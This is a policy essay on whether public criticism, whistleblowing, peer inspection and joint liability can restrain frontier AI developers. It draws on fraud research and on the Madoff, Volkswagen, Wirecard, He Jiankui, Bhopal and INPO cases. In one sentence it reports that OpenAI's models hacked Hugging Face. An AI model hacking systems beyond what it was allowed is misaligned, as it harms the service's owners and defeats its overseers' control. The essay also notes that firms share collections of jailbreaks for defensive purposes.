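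Meanwhile, the leading developers weakened their most demanding promises. Anthropic had committed to pausing, whatever its competitors did, if its models became too dangerous. It now commits only to considering a pause, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI left itself room to adjust its requirements in the same way. Reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its pause commitments and that Meta had weakened its own. Yet Anthropic's safety framework grade rose from C to C+ to B− over the three editions because the document became more detailed. One reviewer wrote in the July 2026 edition that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

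Changes in method make small movements in the scores almost meaningless. The institute used 33 indicators, then 35, then 37. In December it dropped two tests of how well models resist attack and began to count whether firms had signed certain voluntary commitments. In July 2026 it added safety incidents and military work. The panel went from six reviewers to eight to seven, and each reviewer decides how much weight to give an indicator. If one of the seven were replaced by someone who graded OpenAI a third of a letter lower in every area, OpenAI's score would fall by more than 0.04, which is more than the 0.03 fall between December and July that removed the plus sign from its grade.

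Firms also earn credit for answering the institute's own survey. xAI answered in 2025 but not in 2026, and its grade for information sharing fell from C to D. Meta answered in 2026 but not in 2025, and its grade rose from D− to D+. Both firms may have changed how open they are, but part of the difference comes from whether they answered the survey. Max Tegmark told Axios that the response rate "shows that they care". Five of eight firms replied for the December edition, and five of nine replied for the next.

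The clearest sign of influence is a small change in whistleblowing policies. In July 2025 OpenAI was the only developer that had published one, and the institute urged Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to do the same. A year later, only Anthropic had. The results across the three editions are consistent with the idea that public grades can win easy concessions, such as publishing a document, but can't make a company keep a promise that would lose it the lead. The July 2026 reviewers saw evidence only up to 3 June, though, so their grades provide no evidence on whether the much louder criticism later that year worked any better.

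### How to tell whether criticism worked

Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy after the institute asked for it, but California's SB 53, which has whistleblower provisions, took effect in the same period. The institute noted that developers were updating their safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. A company may also have planned a change before anyone complained, as xAI had planned the safety framework it published late.

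The delay to Anthropic's next training run is another example. Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had postponed the run from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. A signatory of the MisAnthropic Statement, then twelve days old, might claim some credit, as might Coxon, the employees who spoke anonymously to Mills, or colleagues who raised the matter only in meetings. Amodei said only that no safety incident had prompted the decision.

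The timing of criticism can also make it look more effective than it is. Critics usually speak up when a developer has just done something unusually bad, and an unusually bad month tends to be followed by a more ordinary one whether or not anyone speaks up. Johnson avoided this problem by comparing offenders that were about equally bad.

Dated internal documents showing that managers changed a plan because of a particular criticism would be better evidence. So would a quick change to exactly what critics had attacked, with no other obvious cause, which is why OpenAI's revised exit agreements are a fairly convincing case. The institute, which examines 37 indicators at nine firms, or 333 combinations, could also run an experiment. It could publish a random half of the minor faults it finds, report the rest to the firms privately, and check a year later which ones the firms had fixed. It would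 have to publish serious dangers at once, so the result would not cover the cases that matter most.

### When a private warning needs a threat behind it

A private warning gives a developer information, which may be enough if the developer is negligent and has overlooked a risk. A reckless developer already knows about the risk, so a warning will change its behaviour only if it changes what the developer expects to lose.

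Suppose that fixing a fault would cost a developer $20 million and bad publicity would cost it $100 million. The developer is better off fixing the fault if it thinks the critic is more than 20% likely to go public. But once the developer has refused, the critic faces the missing hero dilemma again, since going public will hurt the critic and mostly help other people, so a developer that understands this can ignore the warning.

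Critics can make the threat believable by committing themselves in advance. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The company gets time to act quietly, and nobody has to find the courage to speak up at the deadline. Similarly, an evaluator could agree to test a model only if it has the right to publish the results. Z.ai has let outside evaluators publish their results uncensored, according to the institute's December 2025 edition.

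A group that prefers private talks can also rely on other groups to threaten public criticism. Anthropic may listen more carefully to METR because the alternative is another MisAnthropic Statement. If so, METR is free riding, even if it never intended to, because it keeps its access while others take the risk of confrontation.

Private pressure can work without a threat when the developer would give up little by fixing the problem or already agrees that something is wrong. It may also be the better way for rivals to start negotiating a joint slowdown, as long as they later rely partly on inspections instead of trust. It is least suitable when a developer profits from delay and the harm would be irreversible. Scientists who knew that He Jiankui planned to create gene-edited babies objected privately, but he went ahead.

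## Who exposed rogue firms in other industries

Private objections to He Jiankui's plan failed, but one case can't show whether people usually keep quiet about serious wrongdoing. Answering that requires records of many cases, including who spoke first and roughly how many others knew. Corporate fraud has the best such records, because lawyers for American shareholders sue almost automatically when a scandal lowers a company's share price.

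### Who exposed corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009, published in the Journal of Finance in 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They began with 501 shareholder lawsuits and dropped those that courts dismissed, that settled for less than $3 million, or that seemed unsuitable for other reasons. For each of the remaining 216, they read about 800 news articles to find out who first exposed the alleged fraud. Often it was not who the public remembers. For example, they credited the exposure of the energy company Enron to the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal, not to Sherron Watkins, the Enron executive whom the press called its whistleblower.

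In 64 of the 216 cases the company itself revealed the problem, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. The table shows who exposed the other 152. The last column gives more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements.

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of cases | Share weighted by penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 22 | 14% | 14% |
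| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% | 16% |
| Journalists | 20 | 13% | 24% |
| Industry regulators and other public bodies | 20 | 13% | 9% |
| Auditors | 16 | 11% | 7% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 7% | 6% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 5% | 2% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3% | 2% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3% | 4% |

These figures give little reason to expect rival firms to expose fraud. Competitors understand the business and stand to gain customers, yet they and clients together exposed only seven frauds, most of them small. The median penalty in their cases was $7 million, compared with $34 million for all frauds that outsiders or employees exposed. The count may be too low, since a competitor could have secretly tipped off a journalist or an analyst. The count for short sellers is also uncertain, because Dyck and colleagues inferred 17 of the 22 cases from unusually heavy betting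 against the company just before the news broke.

Employees exposed more frauds than any other group, and more than a third of them hid their names. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee reported being fired, quitting under pressure or having their duties changed significantly. That is about 14 of 17 cases, too few for the exact percentage to mean much, but it is even higher than the retaliation rate Beri and Baker found among well-known whistleblowers. Dyck and colleagues point out that these employees presumably expected speaking to be worthwhile, and that those who kept quiet may have had more to lose.

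Within a year of exposing a fraud, 18% of journalists had moved to a better job, compared with 10% of colleagues in similar positions, and none had moved to a worse one. But half of the auditors who exposed a client lost that client within about a year, compared with only about 15% when another outsider exposed the fraud. The whistleblowing auditors didn't win noticeably more business elsewhere to make up for the loss.

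Employees spoke up more often where they could expect a reward. Under the False Claims Act, an American who reports fraud against the federal government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. The government pays for a great deal of healthcare, so employees there are more likely to qualify. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds but only 14% of those in other industries. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that rewards had attracted groundless claims, since weak lawsuits were no more common in healthcare than elsewhere. They also tested whether employees were more willing to speak up in regulated industries or in companies with fewer layers of management, but accounting for either possibility did not remove the difference. However, the percentages imply only about 17 healthcare cases, 7 of them exposed by employees. If employees had kept quiet in three of those seven, their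 share would have been 24%.

Protection without a reward seemed to achieve less. After Congress gave corporate whistleblowers more protection in 2002, the share of frauds that employees exposed fell from 18% to 13%. The same reforms also made auditors far more active, which weakens this evidence. The auditors' share rose from 6% to 24%, which would have lowered everyone else's share even if just as many employees had come forward.

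All these cases settled out of court, so Dyck and colleagues could not separate deliberate fraud from gross negligence or honest mistakes. Charges of recklessness in AI present the same difficulty.

### How much fraud nobody exposes

A study of exposed frauds can't show how many stay hidden. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales used the Enron scandal to estimate this. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, audited about a fifth of America's large public companies. When the scandal broke in late 2001, people began to suspect Andersen's other clients. New auditors went through their books, and journalists and short sellers looked for similar fraud at these companies.

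Suppose Andersen's clients had been committing fraud at the same rate as other companies. If this search exposed old frauds at 3 in every 100 former Andersen clients, while ordinary scrutiny exposed them at 1 in every 100 other companies, then ordinary scrutiny was catching at most a third of frauds, and less if the search missed some too. The real figures were close to this invented example. The best estimate was that only 33% of frauds come to light in normal times (range 24% to 45%), and that about 10% of large public companies are committing securities fraud in an average year.

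The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were no more likely to commit fraud than other companies. Earlier research had found that they were no more likely to have to correct their accounts, but the assumption greatly affects the result. If they had been 1.5 times as likely to commit fraud, the example would imply that ordinary scrutiny catches as many as half of all frauds.

A low detection rate also doesn't prove that witnesses are keeping quiet, because perhaps nobody outside the plot knew. Dyck and colleagues had argued in their first study that few frauds can happen without several employees knowing. Still, after Enron, outsiders looked harder, while employees had no obvious new reason to speak up. The low detection rate was therefore probably due partly to too few people looking.

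### Madoff: a competitor told the regulator

Harry Markopolos discovered Bernard Madoff's fraud, the largest in Wall Street's history, because his employer wanted to compete for Madoff's clients. Madoff claimed to make steady profits from a mixture of shares and options, but he was running a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money. Around the start of 2000, Markopolos's employer, a Boston investment firm called Rampart, asked him to copy the strategy. According to *Testimony of Harry Markopolos* (2009), he suspected a fraud in five minutes and proved it mathematically in less than four hours. Madoff had reported losses in only 3 of 87 months, while the American stock market had fallen in 28. His supposed trades would also have required more options than existed.

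Markopolos first reported Madoff's scheme to the SEC in May 2000 and kept sending new versions of his report until 2008. In testimony recorded in *Assessing the Madoff Ponzi Scheme and Regulatory Failures* (House Committee on Financial Services, 2009), he said the scheme held between $3 billion and $7 billion when he first reported it and $50 billion when it collapsed. Much of that was fictitious profit, so investors lost less cash. Nobody paid Markopolos for the work. He left his reports unsigned because he feared that Madoff might have him killed, and he never approached the industry's own regulator because, as Time reported, Madoff had chaired its predecessor.

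Harry Markopolos was open about being Madoff's competitor and said he wanted a "dirty player" off the field. But he gave his evidence to officials and didn't accuse Madoff in public under his own name. In 2001, a journalist on his team published an article that questioned Madoff's returns without calling them a fraud.

Other firms had reached similar conclusions and told nobody. The SEC's inspector general found that numerous private firms had looked into Madoff and decided not to invest with him (Kotz, 2009, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*). The hedge fund company Renaissance Technologies, which had already invested, grew suspicious in 2003. It halved its investment and later withdrew the rest, according to Newsday. The SEC learned of its doubts only because examiners found emails about them while inspecting Renaissance (Varma, *Madoff and Renaissance Technologies*). Renaissance acted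 much like the many Dutch diarists who avoided an offender. Withdrawing fully protected Renaissance, while a public accusation would have added a risk of being sued and mostly helped other investors.

Kotz counted six substantive complaints to the SEC between 1992 and 2008. The agency opened two investigations and three examinations in response, but never verified through an independent party that Madoff's trades had taken place. Staff asked the brokers' association NASD about his options positions on one date, and a financial institution about his trades over one period. Both replied that there were none, and nobody followed up. Another team drafted a letter requesting trading data but didn't send it because reviewing the reply would have taken too long. Two offices examined Madoff at the same time, and neither knew about the other until Madoff told one of them. Kotz found no sign that anyone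 at the SEC had a corrupt reason to protect him. According to The Washington Times (2009), he told a Senate panel that many of the staff didn't believe such a man could be running a Ponzi scheme.

The SEC's reviews probably made things worse by reassuring investors. Madoff told hesitant investors that the agency had examined him, and some staff at Renaissance wanted to keep the firm's investment because he had survived an earlier investigation. The scheme ended only in December 2008, when Madoff confessed after the financial crisis had drained his cash.

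### Volkswagen: outside researchers tested the cars

Volkswagen's cheating came to light because a nonprofit wanted to show that diesel cars could be clean. From 2008, Volkswagen sold Americans diesel cars with software that recognised a laboratory test and ran the pollution controls properly only during the test. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation paid engineers at West Virginia University less than $100,000 to test three diesel cars on ordinary roads. The council expected the cars to do well because American limits were stricter than European ones, and it hoped to use the results to press for cleaner cars in Europe.

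One of the Volkswagens emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. The researchers published these results in May 2014 without naming the manufacturers or alleging cheating. Regulators, rather than the researchers, confronted Volkswagen. California's air agency ran its own tests and questioned the company for more than a year, while Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a repair that did little. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee ignored instructions and told the California regulators about the software. The company formally admitted using it in September, when regulators were refusing to approve its models for the next year, and the federal government publicly accused the company two weeks later.

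The researchers seem to have lost almost nothing. They had taken measurements and left others to interpret them. The scandal cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion, so this was very cheap enforcement, but it worked because a competent agency in California tested the cars again. The SEC had also received numbers that could not be right, but it asked Madoff to explain them.

It is harder to say what rival carmakers knew. They routinely buy and take apart one another's models. Mazda repeatedly postponed selling a diesel car in the United States because it could not meet the emissions limits and still get the performance it wanted, so its engineers had good reason to wonder how Volkswagen did both. But there is no public evidence that a rival found the software, and no public record of one accusing Volkswagen before the regulators did.

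Some rivals had good reason to keep quiet about diesel emissions. Daimler and Fiat Chrysler later paid large sums to settle American claims that their own diesels cheated on emissions. In 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen had agreed between 2009 and 2014 not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. That case did not concern the cheating software, but companies with such an arrangement were unlikely to denounce each other over diesel emissions. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million between them. Daimler did inform on the other two, and doing so spared it a fine of about €727 million.

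### Wirecard: the regulator turned on the accusers

The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably didn't exist. People had been publicly questioning those accounts since 2008, when a shareholders' association attacked them. Dan McCrum of the Financial Times began publishing doubts in 2015. In 2016, two short sellers, Matthew Earl and Fraser Perring, anonymously released a report that accused Wirecard of involvement in money laundering.

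The decisive documents against Wirecard came from Pav Gill, a company lawyer in Singapore. He had pushed for an inquiry into forged contracts, and Wirecard forced him out in 2018. His mother then contacted journalists on his behalf. Wirecard's shares fell sharply when the Financial Times published the allegations in early 2019.

Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, responded by banning new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months, something it had never done for a single company. In April 2019 it filed a criminal complaint against McCrum, a colleague and several traders on suspicion of market manipulation. Wirecard sued the newspaper. Private investigators followed some of its critics, and hackers targeted their email. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists only in September 2020, after Wirecard had collapsed.

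BaFin had some grounds for suspicion. Short sellers profit when a share price falls, and an unscrupulous one could feed a false story to a reporter. German authorities had prosecuted two men after the 2008 attack for concealing their own bets against the company. But BaFin treated the accusers' possible motives as settling the matter, even though the documents could be checked regardless of who had supplied them. Its ban also looked like an official endorsement of Wirecard, and probably reassured investors much as the SEC's reviews of Madoff had.

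Wirecard's auditor, EY, approved its accounts for about a decade. For several years, EY reportedly failed to seek direct confirmation from the bank that was supposed to hold much of the money. So in both financial cases, the people with the authority to question a third party could have ended the fraud years earlier by asking once and acting on the answer.

Short sellers helped keep the question under discussion. Unlike most people who confront a company, they expected to profit if they were right, which gave them a reason to continue for years. It did not make them credible enough, and the case depended on an employee who had made no such bet and who lost his job.

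### He Jiankui: scientists who knew objected in private

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, altered the genes of human embryos to make them resistant to HIV, and twin girls were born from those embryos in autumn 2018. Scientific bodies had called doing this irresponsible while its safety remained unknown. Several American scientists had some idea of his plans beforehand.

Matthew Porteus of Stanford heard about the plan early that year and told the scientist at length that it was a serious mistake. Stephen Quake, the scientist's former supervisor at Stanford, had urged him to get proper ethical approval. Quake learned of the pregnancy in April, as did the Nobel laureate Craig Mello, who advised the scientist's company. Mello replied that the experiment put the child's health at risk and asked not to hear any more about it, but he remained an adviser until the news broke. Stanford later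 cleared its staff, who had taken no part in the experiment and had raised objections.

None of these scientists went public, and none appears to have alerted the Chinese authorities. On 25 November 2018, MIT Technology Review reported on the project after one of its journalists found records of the trial in a Chinese registry. He Jiankui then announced the births himself. In 2019, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and found that he and his colleagues had forged ethical approval documents.

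The scientists' silence resembles a volunteer's dilemma. One message to the right Chinese official would probably have been enough, and each person who knew could assume someone closer to the project would send it. But there are other explanations. The scientists had learned of the plan in confidence, the approval may have seemed genuine, and no international body existed to receive a report. Some may have thought their advice would be enough.

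Timing mattered more here than in the other cases. Porteus apparently heard about the experiment before the pregnancy began, when a report could still have prevented it. By April it was too late to prevent the pregnancy, and publicity might have harmed the woman. Anyone who waited to see whether private persuasion would work lost the chance to stop the experiment.

### How the cases compare

| | Madoff | Volkswagen | Wirecard | He Jiankui |
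|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the alarm | An analyst at a competing firm, to the SEC | University researchers, then regulators | Short sellers, journalists and a company lawyer | Nobody before the births; then a journalist |
| Who suspected or knew but kept quiet | Investment firms that stayed away | Some of its own staff; rivals' knowledge is unclear | Probably some staff | Several scientists |
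| Time from warning to exposure | 16 years from the first complaint; 8½ from Markopolos's | 16 months from the published tests | 12 years from the first public attack; 5 from McCrum's | About 7 months from the news of the pregnancy |
| What the accusers suffered | Years of unpaid work and fear | Very little | A lost job, lawsuits, surveillance and a criminal complaint | Those who knew made no public accusation |
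| What the authorities did | Investigated badly and reassured investors | Repeated the tests and withheld approval | Acted against the accusers | Prosecuted after the births |

Madoff and Wirecard had persistent, well-informed critics, and both frauds continued mainly because officials did not properly check what the critics had told them. In the other two cases, people who could have raised the alarm much earlier either did not look or did not speak. More confrontation would clearly have helped with He Jiankui. Another unsigned report to the SEC about Madoff would probably have failed like the others, though a public accusation by a firm as respected as Renaissance might have started a run on his fund.

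### What exposed cases leave out

Four well-known scandals, each picked to show a different kind of accuser, can't show how often any kind succeeds. They leave out cases that nobody ever exposed, which makes silence look rarer than it is. They also leave out most cases that somebody stopped early, because those never became famous, and this makes exposure look slower than it is. Madoff's name, for example, would be much less familiar if the SEC had acted on Markopolos's first report. If 90 of 100 frauds came to light within a year at $10 million each, and the other 10 lasted a decade and grew to $1 billion each, a history of great scandals would describe only those 10, and its readers would conclude that exposure normally takes ten years.

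The Arthur Andersen study partly avoids this problem because it compares companies, including those with no known scandal. Nothing similar exists for emissions cheating or secret medical experiments. But even without counting the hidden cases, investigators can often establish who knew about an exposed one and what they did about it. Many firms distrusted Madoff, but the SEC received only six substantive complaints in 16 years. Several scientists knew about the edited embryos, but none is known to have reported them to the authorities. Witnesses were probably no more likely to speak up in the cases that never came out.

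So people who know of serious wrongdoing do appear to stay silent often. But the public needs more accusations with evidence that someone can check, and more officials able to check it, not more accusations of every kind. Fewer than half of the 501 lawsuits that Dyck and colleagues began with survived their filters, and a member of Congress said at the Madoff hearing that the SEC received tens of thousands of complaints. A regulator with that many complaints can easily overlook an important one.

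### Where AI differs

Frauds tend to come to light eventually, because a Ponzi scheme runs out of cash or an auditor asks to see the missing money. An AI developer that takes a reckless risk and gets lucky has no missing money to find, and one that is unlucky is exposed only when the disaster happens. Madoff's investors got much of their cash back after years of legal work, and Volkswagen could buy back its cars but not undo the pollution. A catastrophe caused by AI might not be even partly repaired. The gene-editing case is the closest of the four to this, since nobody can reverse a birth, and it is also the one in which those who knew relied entirely on private advice.

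Frontier AI also has very few firms. Dyck and colleagues drew their cases from a whole economy in which thousands of analysts, auditors and short sellers earn a living by examining companies. AI lacks much of this scrutiny. Short sellers could not bet against Anthropic's shares until November 2026, and a bet on a catastrophe is worthless if nobody survives to collect it. No AI auditing profession has the access and legal duties of financial auditors. Having few firms might help in one way, since each can watch its rivals closely. But the three German carmakers were also a small group that knew one another's technology well, and they used that closeness to avoid competing.

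The accusers in the older cases also had a standard to check against. Markopolos could show that Madoff's options did not exist, and the West Virginia engineers could compare their readings with a legal limit. Anyone who understood the subject could repeat the check and get the same answer. Charges against AI developers can seldom be checked this way. The Midas Project's dispute with OpenAI was over how to interpret the company's own framework, and METR had no agreed threshold for judging Anthropic's risk report.

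## Whether firms can be made to police one another

AI developers could reach an understanding about safety, as the German carmakers did about exhaust gases, unless a rival's disaster would hurt them enough that speaking up served them better than staying silent. They already face some of that harm because they share a reputation, and a law could add to it.

### Why shared reputation pulls two ways

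An accident at one company often lowers the value of its competitors, because outsiders assume that similar firms run similar risks. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) cites earlier research on this. When one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by 1% on average. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that issued the recall.

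Losses like these give a firm a reason to prevent a rival's accident, but also a reason to keep quiet about the rival's faults. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion would lose 1% of its value, or $10 billion, if a competitor had a serious accident. Lowering the chance of that accident by ten percentage points is worth $1 billion to the developer. But if a public accusation frightened investors half as much as an accident would, the accuser would lose $5 billion for certain. Speaking out would pay only if it lowered the chance of an accident by more than 50 percentage points. A private complaint avoids that loss, so a firm that shares a reputation with its competitor has reason to complain privately, and to stay silent if the competitor won't listen.

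### Chemical firms after Bhopal

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Barnett and King tested whether the disaster made the fortunes of American chemical firms more dependent on one another. They collected 92 smaller accidents from 1980 to 2000 that had each injured or killed someone. For 735 firms with chemical operations, they compared the share price five days after each accident with the price expected from the wider market's movements.

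Before Bhopal, the average accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same industry by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the end of 1989, it lowered them by about 1.1%, roughly what the firm responsible for an accident lost over the whole period. After 1989, the harm to other firms was negligible.

The change around 1990 coincided with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that the industry's trade association made a condition of membership. Barnett and King checked whether investors were forgetting Bhopal, and found that the time since the disaster did not explain the change. Their figure for the years before Bhopal is uncertain because only about 4% of their observations come from that period.

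Responsible Care does not seem to have worked by making members cleaner. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox found that members did not reduce their pollution any faster than non-members. No outside body checked whether members followed the programme's codes. But members opened their plants to thousands of tours and talked to local officials, and the association spent millions on advertising. Barnett and King think this openness reassured people, although they did not measure it directly. Their evidence is that the programme reduced the harm from accidents at members' plants, whoever would have suffered it. Members were no better protected than non-members from other firms' accidents, so firms could benefit from the industry's improved reputation without joining.

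Members may have become safer in ways that emissions data don't show, since pollution is not the same as accident risk. But if the programme mostly improved public relations, it weakened a reason for firms to police one another. A firm has a reason to step in if it expects to lose 1.1% of its value from a competitor's accident, but not if it expects to lose nothing. The programme did later discipline some members, partly because published articles had suggested that it wasn't reducing pollution, so it apparently needed outside criticism before it acted.

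### How the nuclear operators' institute works

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, American electricity companies went much further and set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Its founding chairman said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee".

A team of INPO staff and experienced workers from other plants spends two weeks at each site every two years, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. They watch people work and review operating data, and the plant's managers have to answer the team's criticisms in writing. Between visits, INPO monitors data on equipment and incidents. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calling the process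 "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

INPO keeps its reports and ratings from the public but shares them with people who can embarrass a plant's owner. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees described an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the chief executives how every company's plants had scored. If a company doesn't improve, INPO can go to its board and press for new leaders, according to slides published by the think tank CSIS. A poor rating can also raise a plant's insurance premium or reduce its cover. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and senior executives responded with a review that gave it more authority.

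The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much peer pressure depended on the regulator. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. In March 1987, the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant down, so it stopped earning money. The following January, INPO's president wrote to the owner that its corporate culture had to change, and this pressure helped to remove the owner's chairman and president soon afterwards.

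INPO's members benefit privately from its advice. One of its executives told Camacho that restarting a reactor after a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, and research at MIT in 1998 linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so INPO isn't solely responsible for the industry's later record. The blogger Devanney complains that the big utilities control INPO and that a plant's dues are about as large as its liability insurance premium.

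The arrangement may be harder to maintain with new firms. By April 2026, only one of nine companies in a federal programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. The NRC also planned to inspect existing plants less often, which Nieh justified by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If other regulators reason the same way, an industry body's success could lead them to reduce the government supervision that helped it succeed.

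### What AI has instead

| What restrains a nuclear operator | Nearest equivalent for a frontier developer in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regular inspections by staff from other companies | Reviews by outside evaluators whom the developer invites |
| Confidential ratings that other chief executives see | Public grades from a campaign group |
| Pressure from other chief executives, up to the board | Occasional public remarks |
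| Compulsory insurance, with terms that depend partly on safety ratings | No compulsory insurance against catastrophes |
| A regulator that can shut a plant | The European Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model; improvised export controls in the United States |

In 1979 most American utilities also had regional monopolies, so a company lost no customers by letting another's engineers inspect it. AI developers compete directly and guard details of how they train their models. An inspector from a rival lab could learn things worth billions of dollars.

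The Frontier Model Forum is the nearest thing AI has to INPO. Its members in June 2026 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its director's testimony to Congress (Meserole, 2026). Under a March 2025 agreement, they exchange confidential information about ways around models' safeguards, attempts to steal or manipulate models, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* describes shared collections of jailbreaks and plans to include developers outside the group.

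This work helps members protect their own models, but it does not police their conduct. The Forum does not inspect or rate its members, and an article in Lawfare points out that it has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. xAI, which employees of rival firms had accused of recklessness, was not a member. When a member learns of a competitor's weakness through the Forum, it does so in confidence, which makes a public accusation harder.

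Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that the same free-rider problem, which would affect an inspectorate too, leads developers to invest too little in joint emergency preparations. Utilities overcame this problem after an accident that frightened all of them, and AI developers may have been moving the same way after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working with competitors on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

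*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body, tentatively given that name, by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Its model is FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves. Brokers generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them under the supervision of the SEC. Even so, Markopolos did not trust FINRA enough to report Madoff to it. The AI companies planned to start without government oversight, and nobody had set out what powers the new body would have.

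Some firms may never join. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) says that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against such a body. According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), the founders did not expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta or many developers of open models, and some people in the industry feared that the new body would shut out competitors. Meta and xAI did sign a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls in late September, but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes that commitment as self-regulation too.

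### Friedman's proposal for joint liability

A law could give rivals a reason to intervene even if they never join a club. Courts can't collect more than a company has, so a developer has little financial reason to guard against damage beyond that amount. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes joint liability, which would make the other frontier developers share the cost of any damage that the responsible firm can't cover. Riskier firms would pay more. A formula would estimate each firm's riskiness from factors such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

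Suppose developer A causes a disaster that does $200 billion of damage, but can pay only $60 billion. Its rivals B, C and D would owe the other $140 billion, divided according to their riskiness scores, and each would lose another $5 billion from the damage to their shared reputation. Suppose also that the disaster has a 2% chance of happening, and that any one rival could halve that chance by confronting A, at a cost to itself of $400 million.

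| Rival | Riskiness score | Share of the $140 billion | Gain from halving the risk, without the rule | Gain with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5 | $70 billion | $50 million | $750 million |
| C | 3 | $42 billion | $50 million | $470 million |
| D | 2 | $28 billion | $50 million | $330 million |

Without the rule, no firm would spend $400 million to gain $50 million. Under the rule, B or C would profit even by acting alone. D would not profit from acting alone, but it would be willing to pay a third of the cost.

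A rule that spreads losses could also make A more careless. Friedman's main answer is that A's competitors should pay only once A has exhausted its own funds, so A still stands to lose everything it has. He accepts that bankrupting a developer could be a mistake if its staff or technology then went to a less careful owner, and suggests alternatives such as making A repay its competitors over time. Competitors, instead of the public, would bear the losses from any remaining carelessness, which gives them a stronger reason to watch A.

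American nuclear operators have lived under a similar rule since 1975. If an accident exceeds the damaged plant's insurance, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute, currently up to about $160 million per reactor. The blogger Reddy argues that this gave every operator a stake in the others' safety. But the operators created INPO only in 1979, after Three Mile Island. The delay is weak evidence against Friedman's idea, because their liability until then was just $5 million per reactor. It does suggest that a small shared liability won't make firms police one another.

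### How joint liability could fail

The rule turns a missing hero dilemma into a volunteer's dilemma, so B and C might still wait for each other. If they can't agree who should act and each randomises as in Diekmann's model, B stays passive 85% of the time and C 53%, so neither acts 45% of the time. Experiments suggest that B, which has the most to gain, would act more often than the model predicts. The rivals could also share the expense through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Friedman notes that many large American law firms already insure themselves this way even though they compete for clients. He also suggests an explicit exemption from antitrust law for safety agreements between developers.

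Collusion is a more serious danger. After a disaster, the rivals owe money only if a court finds A liable, so B would save $70 billion if the evidence against A never came out. A written warning that B sent before the disaster could help victims prove that A knew about the risk. B would therefore have good reason to raise its concerns by telephone, and to lobby for laws under which courts rarely hold developers liable. Friedman acknowledges that his rule would achieve little under such laws.

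Lawmakers could reduce this danger by excusing any firm that had given a regulator specific, accurate evidence before the disaster. If B reported A and escaped its share, C would owe $84 billion and D $56 billion, so each of them would want to report first. Daimler avoided its fine in the European emissions case by informing on the other carmakers. However, firms might then file defensive reports about every competitor, making the important reports harder to find.

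Rivals also can't discipline a firm for decisions they don't know about. Friedman is right that developers have better technical knowledge than regulators and can act faster, but B's engineers don't know what A's managers decided last week. INPO solved this problem by sending people inside plants. Joint liability would give B a reason to demand the same access, but A would have a reason to refuse if it had something to hide. A law could require every liable firm to admit independent inspectors, who could report on safety without revealing commercial secrets.

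Friedman's formula also has a weakness, because it relies on computing power, model size and revenue, which measure a developer's size better than its carefulness. A firm that doubled its spending on security would owe as much as before, and a careless firm could reduce its share by selling less. An independent safety rating would work better, but somebody would have to produce it.

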